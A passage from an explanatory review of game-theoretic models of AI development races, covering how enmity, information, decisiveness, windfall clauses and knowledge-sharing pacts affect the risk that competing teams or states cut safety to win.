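In the third case, all capabilities are public, and the outcome depends on the runner-up. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and S its safety level. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below S − Δ, and its expected payoff would be about S − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)S. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

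S − Δ > (1 − e)S, which is the same as S > Δ/e.

The leader wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. If it were safer than Δ/e, the runner-up would cut corners on safety and win.

A leader that is 0.1 ahead at e = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. Every team can work this out beforehand, but none can do better by changing only its own safety level. The runner-up's safety level is 0, so if the leader were more careful, it would lose to a team that was certain to cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model. In the limiting case that matches the original, the runner-up's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's, which is 0 when e = 1.

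At e = 1, the runner-up gets nothing whether it loses or there is a disaster, so it has no reason to want a safer race. At lower enmity, both teams can want a safer race and still not get one. With the same lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the runner-up 0.1. Their expected payoffs are 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both were fully safe, so both would sign an enforceable agreement to be fully safe. Without enforcement, the runner-up could cut its safety to just under 0.9 and win, getting almost 0.9 instead of 0.5.

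The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so if µ is no larger than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). If µ is larger than e, some leads are big enough for full safety. Because safety can't exceed 1, the formula then has an added term, (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

The table applies these formulas to races with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
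|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In all of these cases, the teams accept a high chance of disaster, but the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team were fully safe.

### What makes the race more or less dangerous

In this model, lower enmity (e) always reduces the danger. With public information and a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent at e = 1, 80 percent at e = 0.5, 50 percent at e = 0.2 and zero at e = 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

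With private information, however, a lot of danger remains even if the teams hardly mind losing. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.1, the formulas give a 39 percent chance of disaster, compared with 10 percent with public information and zero with no information. Each team would like the race to be safer, but if it takes more care, it may lose to a weaker, less careful team, so its precautions may only change who causes the disaster. In this case, the teams would need to be on friendly terms and also know how careful the other is.

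The race gets safer as skill matters more relative to risk-taking. The next table shows the probability of disaster with two teams at e = 1.

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |

As µ approaches 0, cutting corners alone determines who wins, and every team drops all its precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman think people can do little about µ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little. In this model, then, teams' beliefs about the risk don't by themselves determine whether they hold back. If two groups of teams had the same beliefs and the same enmity, one could race to near-certain disaster while the other stayed almost perfectly safe, only because shortcuts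 gained more in the first group's technology.

More teams usually mean more danger. With no information, each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by being careless. With public information, the top two teams are more likely to be close together when there are more teams. The average gap between them is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their result as showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

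Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 2, weak teams win more often and adding teams raises the risk again, from 19 percent with two teams to 44 percent with five. The exception therefore applies to races that are already fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up, except in very specific situations, and they point out that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. They consider mergers more useful.

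Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were most surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows anything, including its own capability. With maximum enmity and µ above 1, it is most dangerous when everything is public. With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, a disaster requires a weak winner, so all the teams must be weak. A disaster with public information requires only that the top two teams be close in capability. For large µ, the private risk therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n and the public risk only in proportion to 1/µ. At lower enmity the order can reverse, as it does in the first table at e = 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private only when a small lead is highly decisive.

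If the original finding holds, it creates a problem for the verification that makes restraint possible in a stag hunt. An inspector who confirms that a rival is being careful will probably also learn how advanced the rival is, and two governments that discover they are equally advanced have more reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could keep their private knowledge secret when enmity or µ is high, but they concede that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

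### How the stakes enter

Nothing in the formulas measures the size of the prize or the number of people a disaster would kill. Winning always counts as 1 and disaster as 0, so the stakes matter only through e. If victory, defeat and disaster are worth V, L and K to a team, then

e = (V − L)/(V − K).

Doubling the values of winning, losing and disaster leaves e unchanged, but raising only the value of winning increases it. For example, if winning is worth 100, losing 50 and disaster 0, e is 0.5. If winning is worth 200 instead, e is 0.75. A worse disaster lowers e, because losing then seems mild by comparison.

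This allows a comparison with the LessWrong game, in which the winner gains W, the loser loses W, and each player loses D in a disaster. On the scale used here, e is 2W/(W + D), which is 1 if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 0.2 if it is nine times as bad, and 0.02 if it is 99 times as bad. When D = 9W, players in that game who trust each other can hold back once the risk passes 10 percent. But in this model, a leader with the same values and a known lead of 0.1 accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and would need a lead of 0.2 to be fully safe.

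The more a team fears the disaster, the smaller the lead it needs before it takes full precautions. With D = 99W, a lead of 0.02 is enough. But if two teams are exactly level and know it, Δ is 0, and the winner takes no precautions for any e above 0 and any finite D.

The 2013 model already allows catastrophe to be far worse than defeat, although this is hard to see from its notation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents its two-state model as an improvement because the harm from losing control of a superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning safely. It sets the value of a safe win to 1, of a safe loss to 1 − W and of a catastrophe to −C. On the 2013 model's scale, this is an enmity (e) of W/(1 + C). A catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good (C = 9), with a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1), gives e = 0.1. The two models differ mainly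 in what the players can choose and how much luck affects the race.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model also covers disasters short of extinction, from which society recovers, as long as they harm all the competitors equally. Their example is an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology. A company that cares only about profit and doesn't expect anyone to die could therefore have the same payoffs as one that fears for humanity.

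### Sharing the winner's prize

If teams race because losing is so much worse than winning, making defeat less bad should slow them down. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, mainly out of concern for fairness. AI companies that signed it would commit in advance to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 model to see whether it would also make the race safer, and whether companies would want to sign it.

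The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. The companies also have a "donation enmity", d, which measures how bad it is for them that the money goes to those causes instead of staying with them. If d is 0.4, they consider this 40 percent as bad as a disaster, so a fully donated prize is worth 0.6 to winner and losers alike. Because everyone values the donated part equally, the companies compete only for the rest, and they behave as if enmity had fallen from e to

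e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the whole prize is pledged, this is 0, and every company chooses full safety.

Signing can be in a firm's own interest. With two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 percent if the firms know each other's capabilities, and each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58 before it learns who is ahead. With a full pledge, there is no disaster and each firm gets 1 − d, so both gain by signing if d is below about 0.4.

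The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms, µ = 1 and e = 1, each firm expects a payoff of only about 0.03 without a clause, because it would probably lose and the winner would probably cause a disaster. Such firms would sign a full pledge even if they considered the donations nearly as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making the race more dangerous to encourage signatures, since the clause might fail.

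Firms may have to pledge most of the prize to make the race safe. In the race with a lead of 0.1, e = 1 and d = 0.5, pledging half the prize lowers the effective enmity only to two thirds. The leader's safety rises from 0.10 to 0.15, which still leaves an 85 percent chance of disaster. Full safety requires a pledge of about 95 percent. The leader then expects 0.53 instead of 0.10, even though it has pledged almost the whole prize, and the runner-up expects 0.47 instead of nothing.

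Bova and colleagues also found that firms would seldom back out after learning who was ahead. The leader prefers the clause to no clause unless it is so far ahead that it would have been safe, or nearly safe, anyway. However, it may want to renegotiate a smaller pledge. In the example above, a leader that had signed a full pledge would learn that 95 percent was enough.

A bigger difficulty is making the winner pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so a single refusal cancels it. It also requires a prize that can be divided. A company can donate profits, but it is harder to see how a state could donate most of a decisive military advantage and leave its rival feeling safe. The result therefore probably applies better to companies than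 to the United States and China, although in Abraham and colleagues' model of states, a larger payoff for the second mover also made restraint stable. Tan's *The Suicide Region* gives a threshold for how much of the prize rivals would have to share.

The clause makes the firms in this model safer because losing the race becomes less bad for them, not because they become more worried. They know the odds of disaster exactly, with or without the clause.

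### Simplifications that affect the result

When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in 2016, they added a condition to the abstract: "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". Some of the model's assumptions make racing look more inevitable than it may be.

The model's first simplification is that each team chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh class it among static games, in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe teams gradually cutting their safety in response to each other, but only to explain how they might arrive at the equilibrium. No team can promise to stay careful for as long as its rivals do, or threaten to speed up if they don't, as countries can in the repeated RAND game. Nor can a team become more careful after a frightening accident or a worrying test result. A company that believes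 in the danger might plan to race in the early years and become cautious near the end, but the model can't represent that plan. A longer game could also make matters worse. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game with many moves, pausing would be rational only until preempting the rival benefited a state more than further safety work did.

In the model, all teams also have the same enmity, though "Racing to the Precipice" mentions that this could vary. With public information, the leader's safety depends on whether the runner-up wants to overtake, so the enmity in the formula Δ/e is the runner-up's. A leader that would be happy to see its rival succeed must still cut corners if the rival would hate to lose. For example, suppose a company that wants safe AI, whoever builds it, is 0.1 ahead of a company with an enmity of 1. Its safety level would be 0.1, the same as if it were just as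 hostile. Its good intentions would make no difference unless it could change the runner-up's attitude or increase its lead.

A third assumption is that teams can cut safety by tiny amounts and that the highest score always wins. Together, these explain why two equally capable teams take no precautions at all. If both are at the same safety level above 0, either can guarantee a win by being very slightly less safe, with almost no extra risk. Roussel and colleagues allow only two choices, a full pause or a race with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and luck partly determines who wins. With their formulas, fairly low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and a winner-takes-all prize, two evenly matched states can both pause if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if the other races. In the 2013 model, the same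 two states would take no precautions, making disaster certain.

Which version is more realistic depends on whether teams can cut safety in small steps or only in large ones. Governments might choose between a moratorium and no moratorium, as Roussel and colleagues argue. Companies can shorten testing a week at a time, which is closer to the 2013 model. But a week's head start doesn't guarantee a win, so even for companies the 2013 model probably overstates how much a tiny cut gains.

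The model also assumes that some team always builds the AI, and that a team can remove all the danger by giving up a fixed amount of speed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe at any speed, slowing down would not be enough, and the highest safety level available might be well below 1. Careful engineering would also not remove the dangers of war and of a coup by the winner, which Katzke and Futerman emphasise.

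Finally, the 2013 model assumes that safety always slows a team down and never helps it win. But unsafe products can drive away customers, damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits, so some precautions pay for themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the provider of a large language model and the firms that build products on it, all choosing how much to invest in safety to maximise profit. Safety-related costs can rise with use, which gives a firm a commercial reason to invest even if it ignores catastrophic risk. A race between such firms would start from a higher level of safety than the 2013 model predicts. However, customers reward the precautions they notice, such as fewer harmful answers or fewer leaks of their data. A company gains much less commercially from checking whether a system it hasn't released could escape its control, so for that work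 the conflict between safety and speed probably remains.

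## Capability gaps and what rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, and rivals who know they are close together take the biggest risks. But a real race may last long enough for competitors to learn how to use the technology safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that can wait for that knowledge or deploy the technology without it, and found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one.

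### A race in which waiting teaches safety

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both states see each other's level and decide simultaneously whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 1 can deploy only a weak version of the technology, while a state at level 2 can choose between the weak version and a strong one. At the end of each period, each state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level, so a state that is behind can catch up by luck. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger.

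A state that deploys earlier may win, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. The risk of disaster is highest when a state deploys the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 2 that deploys the weak version faces a smaller risk than a state at level 1 that deploys the same version, because the level 2 state understands it better.

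If the two states deploy different versions, the one with the stronger version acts first, and if it wins, the other never gets a turn. If they deploy the same version, each has an even chance of acting first. A leader may therefore deploy a strong version to preempt a reckless rival, ending the race before the rival causes a disaster.

Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, so e measures enmity on the same scale as in the 2013 model. Both states know all the risks and prefer defeat to disaster. Stafford and colleagues assume that each state's choice depends only on current knowledge levels, so states can't punish each other for past behaviour. Where the model has several equilibria, they study the one with the lowest risk, so real rivals could do worse.

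### When catching up makes the race safer

In an example that uses their figures for the risks and the pace of learning, each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level. A laggard at level 1 that deploys the weak version has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 that deploys the same version has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Deploying the strong version instead would raise its chance of winning only to 14 percent but its risk of disaster to 11 percent.

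Suppose the laggard is certain to lose unless it ends the race at once. Deploying gives it a 14 percent chance of doing so and an 11 percent chance of disaster. If defeat is a loss of e and disaster a loss of 1, deploying is worthwhile when 0.14e is larger than 0.11, which means e must be above about 0.79. Allowing for the chance that the laggard will catch up barely changes this threshold.

The next table gives the total chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules. The two right-hand columns compare a race between a level 2 state and a level 1 state with a race between two level 2 states.

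| Enmity | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Disaster, uneven race | Disaster, level race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Waits | Waits | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Deploys weak version | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys weak version | Deploys weak version | 41% | 7% |

With moderate enmity, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so the uneven race is safer. The difference is tiny at e = 0.5 because in both races only states at level 2 deploy, and they use the weak version, which carries a 1 percent risk each time. At e = 0.9, the laggard deploys while still behind, which is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to bring victory, and the uneven race becomes about six times as dangerous as the even race. A laggard that catches up still deploys the weak version, but the risk each time is 1 percent instead of 11 percent.

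A hostile laggard makes the race more dangerous only if it also has a high enough chance of winning. A 3 percent chance with each deployment is enough, but at 1 percent the same laggard would wait, and the chance of disaster would be about 8 percent whether the race was uneven or level.

Fear of disaster can prevent this gamble. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state with an enmity of 0.79 considers disaster only about 1.5 times as bad as losing. A laggard that considers disaster nine times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.2 and waits. But at that enmity the leader still deploys the weak version, and the chance of disaster is about 7 percent.

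A leader facing a reckless laggard might want its rival to catch up. At e = 0.9, the leader's expected payoff is about −0.51 if it is ahead and −0.49 if the two are level, so it would gain slightly by giving the laggard its knowledge, even if it got nothing in return. The laggard would gain much more, with its payoff rising from −0.84 to −0.49.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They are cautious about this advice and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk. Openness is less reliable because leaked secrets can lower the risk by bringing two hostile rivals level, but can also raise it by turning a hopeless laggard into a capable one.

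Evenly matched rivals act much more safely in this model than in the 2013 model, partly because they can't gain an edge by taking slightly more risk. They can choose only between a weak and a strong version that differ greatly in risk, and even the strong one may not win. The model also assumes that a state that catches up has learned to use the weak version more safely, which may not hold for AI. A country that caught up by stealing a rival's finished system, without the research behind it, would gain capability but little knowledge of how to control it.

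Stafford and colleagues also assume that waiting eventually removes all the danger. But they get similar results when some risk remains even at the highest level of knowledge, when more than two states compete, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. With three states and intermediate enmity, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard.

### How safety research can increase the danger

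If safety research makes a technology less dangerous, states that had been holding back may decide to deploy it. Economists call this risk compensation. It usually cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit, as with seat belts, but in Stafford and colleagues' model it can cancel more than the whole benefit.

In another of their examples, deploying the weak version ends the race half the time, and deploying the strong version ends it 95 percent of the time. A state at level 2 that deploys the weak version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The next table shows the total chance of disaster if researchers reduce the risk of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. The figures are again calculated from the model's rules, for a race that starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1.

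| Risk per deployment of the most powerful version | Total risk, e = 0.3 | Total risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At e = 0.3 and a risk of 25 percent, both states wait, and they deploy only the weak version if they draw level. The total risk is 4 percent. When researchers lower the risk to 15 percent, each state deploys the most powerful version it can at every stage, which makes the race about four times as dangerous even though the technology is much safer. Even if researchers made the most powerful version almost as safe as the cautious option, the total risk would still be a little over 5 percent.

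At e = 0.6, the same research makes the race safer, because the states would have deployed their most powerful versions anyway. Safety research can backfire at this level of enmity too, but only when the initial risk is above about 30 percent, since a lower risk doesn't deter such hostile states. Risk compensation is therefore a bigger problem between rivals who are already fairly cautious. If fear of disaster keeps them from deploying a technology, evidence that it is somewhat safer weakens their restraint.

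Autonomous weapons could be an example. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. If the weapons became more reliable but were still dangerous, governments might decide they no longer need human supervision. The researchers suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

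A related model gives a reason to doubt that total risk will often rise. In 2022, Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, released an interactive version of a model that Trager, Stafford and Dafoe had built with two other researchers. Developers in that model choose from a range of combinations of safety and performance. After a safety breakthrough they take more risk, which can erase the benefit. The group considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires both an improvement that applies at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. The sharp increase in the table occurs partly because states can choose only between two versions, so a small change in risk can cause a large change in behaviour.

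Risk compensation therefore seems more likely to offset some of the benefit of safety research than to make the research harmful. In both models, safety research helps most when developers are already reckless, because a developer already pushing performance as far as it can has little room to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk.

### How decisive a small lead is

Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the 2013 game, in which states choose their safety levels once, but they let luck affect who wins. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, as before. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

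1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The decisiveness parameter, m, determines how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, both states have an even chance whatever their performance. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5, and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

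Decisiveness matters most when two states are level and know it. Suppose each has a safety level of s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by εm/4, and each extra win is worth es to it, so it gains εmes/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster in those cases is now more likely, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

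s = 2/(me), or full safety if m is no larger than 2/e.

Bitter enemies who are equally capable may take every precaution if cutting corners does little to help them win. At maximum enmity (e = 1), two equally capable rivals are fully safe if m is 2, but they accept a 60 percent chance of disaster if m is 5 and a 90 percent chance if m is 20. In the 2013 model, the same two rivals would take no precautions at all.

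Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a research programme, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. Their example is the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to predict how long the work would take, and it rapidly expanded the project. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller and other physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

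The United States also entered the war in December 1941, so growing confidence in the science isn't the only possible explanation. But if AI follows the same pattern, developers could become less careful as they approach the goal, even if they fear disaster as much as before. A mistaken belief that success is close and predictable could have the same effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against unfounded hype about rapid progress.

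### What happens when rivals learn each other's strength

When two states learn how capable they both are, they have less reason to cut corners if one is far ahead, but more reason if they are nearly level, because a small cut in safety could then decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that either effect can be stronger.

For example, suppose m is 10 and e is 1. Two states that learn they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If they learn instead that one leads by 0.5 in capability, the leader chooses about 0.49 and the laggard about 0.13. The leader wins about 80 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 58 percent.

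Averaged over all the capabilities the states might have, public information is less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, exceeds 6. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of races. A race in which states don't know their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one with private information.

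If two rival states know that they are level, each cuts corners only because a tiny advantage could win the race. When m falls, small leads matter less, so that motive weakens quickly and both states become much more careful. If each state knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from weak states that know they are weak. They cut corners because they will probably lose otherwise, and a small fall in m weakens that motive less.

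Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that public information can be more dangerous than private information therefore depends on their assumption that the best performer always wins. Even under that assumption, the difference can disappear. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, their formulas give almost the same risk, about 49 percent, whether information is private or public. The later result doesn't contradict theirs, but it is the better guide because luck plays some part in any real research programme. The exception is when the race is nearly over and both sides know what remains to be done.

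An inspection that reveals two countries are level does little harm if neither could win by skipping a few safety tests. The same discovery in the last months of a decisive race could make both countries reckless, so governments have reason to set up inspections early.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases.

| What the rival knew | Small gap | Large gap |
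|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: no race | Missile race of the 1950s: dangerous |
| Public capabilities | Space race after Sputnik: dangerous | Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states hold back |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength, hoping the United States would give up. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were behind and built missiles faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

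These cases show that beliefs about a rival's strength can speed up a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from testing each one less carefully. The cases also differ in much more than what rivals knew about each other. South Africa's neighbours, for example, were far less able to start a nuclear race than the Soviet Union was.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to the disaster, for example because both states run dangerous tests. They weight the winner's safety level by γ and the loser's by 1 − γ. When no state knows its own capability and m is very large, two states with µ = 1 and e = 1 accept a 50 percent chance of disaster if only the winner's safety counts (γ = 1). If both count equally (γ = 0.5), they accept a 75 percent chance, because each gets only half the benefit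 of its own precautions. Neither state can leave this race, whereas in the two-player game with independent dangers, a rival's project could lead a player to stay out.

The race also becomes more dangerous when one state fears a disaster less than the other. That state takes fewer precautions, and the more fearful state responds by reducing its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest this might happen when a democracy races an autocracy, but they don't measure how much either kind of government fears a disaster from AI.

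### Exchanging knowledge for restraint

In a longer race, states can also use information to enforce an agreement, as in the repeated RAND game. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a model of this kind to study a pact in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard stops competing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

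In every period, each state decides whether to fund research. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, which are larger for a state that has the knowledge to itself. Any discovery could also be the breakthrough that leads to "transformative AI". The state that makes this breakthrough first gains in every later period, and the other state loses.

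Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both return to racing. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Accidents also become less frequent, because only one state does research and it shares only what it has already tested.

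The pact may work only at certain capability gaps. In the main example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then gets a payoff of 1 in each period and the loser gets −4.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the pact | Keeps the pact | Race |
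| 2 | Keeps the pact | Keeps the pact | Pact |
| 3 or more | Keeps the pact | Breaks the pact | Race |

A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader three discoveries ahead has little to fear from a race and can widen its lead by withholding a discovery. With these values, both keep the pact only when the gap is two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". More than one gap can work with other values.

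Raising the stakes can make agreement easier. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact whatever the capability gap, but the leader would always refuse because it no longer fears defeat enough. The leader in this model shares its knowledge partly from a selfish fear that the laggard will win, alongside its fear of accidents.

The outcome also depends on the benefits of ordinary AI. If they are small enough, a laggard that is far behind drops out of the race with or without a pact. If they are very large, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself and the laggard prefers to make its own, so they can't reach an agreement whatever the gap between them. A highly profitable commercial AI industry would make this pact harder to reach, even if both governments were just as worried about accidents.

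The leader could pay the laggard to stay out, but a laggard that does no research falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager found that payments work better in some cases and sharing knowledge in others. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away.

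The pact can hold without perfect inspections. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, and the pact still holds if accidents are damaging enough or the breakthrough is distant enough to make cheating unattractive. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to hand over one piece of knowledge at regular intervals. This also sustains the pact for some parameter values, but it can break down if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

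Stafford and Trager compare their pact with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and the treaty committed its members to sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Several countries that were close to being able to build a bomb objected to the first draft because it offered them too little. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States saw the treaty as this kind of bargain, and some studies have found that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek weapons. Security guarantees from the nuclear powers probably also persuaded some countries to hold back.

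A more important difference is that the nuclear powers already had their weapons when they negotiated the treaty, so other countries were accepting an existing advantage. Under an AI pact, the laggard would have to let its rival be the first to build something that neither has yet, which might allow the rival to dominate it. In the model, the laggard accepts this loss only because it would probably lose the race anyway and gets useful technology in return. A government that thought it could still catch up would have less reason to agree.

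The pact also does not address the danger of the breakthrough itself. In the model, accidents happen during ordinary research, and transformative AI brings only a gain for the winner and a loss for the loser. Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, but in their model the leader does not choose a level of safety.

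## Who bears the disaster: shared catastrophe and private loss

In nearly all the models so far, a disaster harms every player, whoever caused it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first released in December 2025, revised in May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan found that if a disaster would hurt both rivals equally, its size does not affect when they deploy, so the prospect of a worse one does not make them hold back longer.

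### How the disaster drops out of the decision

Two players are developing AGI, and the race ends when one of them deploys it. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and each player loses D. The probability π rises with the time τ that the players have spent on safety research, at a learning rate λ:

π = 1 − exp(−λτ).

The leader is the player that deploys first. The follower gets a share S of the value, which is 0 if the winner takes everything. Their expected payoffs are:

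Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan assumes that a player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when the player compares them. What remains is the preemption threshold, the value of V above which each player wants to be first:

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Deployment is worth its risk to the leader only if the leader's payoff is above 0. That gives the survival threshold, which does depend on D:

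V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

The table gives both thresholds for a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) with I = 10 and π = 0.8.

| Loss in a disaster (D) | Players deploy above | Deployment is worth its risk above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose V is 20 and D is 100. The leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. Each player would rather lead, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. If D is 1,000, leading gives −194 and following gives −200, so leading is still better by 6.

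A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without delaying anyone. In proving this (Proposition 3), Tan subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold, which gives a negative number that falls as D rises, and then drops the minus sign. His conclusion is still correct.

The probability of disaster still matters, because a player can't collect the prize from an unsafe AI. In a winner-takes-all race, a player deploys when πV, the chance that the AI is safe times the prize, exceeds I, the cost of deployment. If both players thought the AI was only 5 percent likely to be safe, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 200. Yudkowsky and Soares are partly right too, since near-certain disaster discourages racing. But if the prize were worth 10,000 and deployment still cost 10, players would race at any chance of safety above 0.1 percent.

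The firms in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model reason in much the same way, and they race even when achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect these firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a first strike survives, so its payoff for waiting is about 0. The threshold for striking is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. This is the same formula as the survival threshold in a winner-takes-all race, so it rises with D. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a January 2026 version of the argument for policymakers, presents the danger of extinction as a fixed condition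 of the AI race that no longer deters either side.

### When the rival might wait

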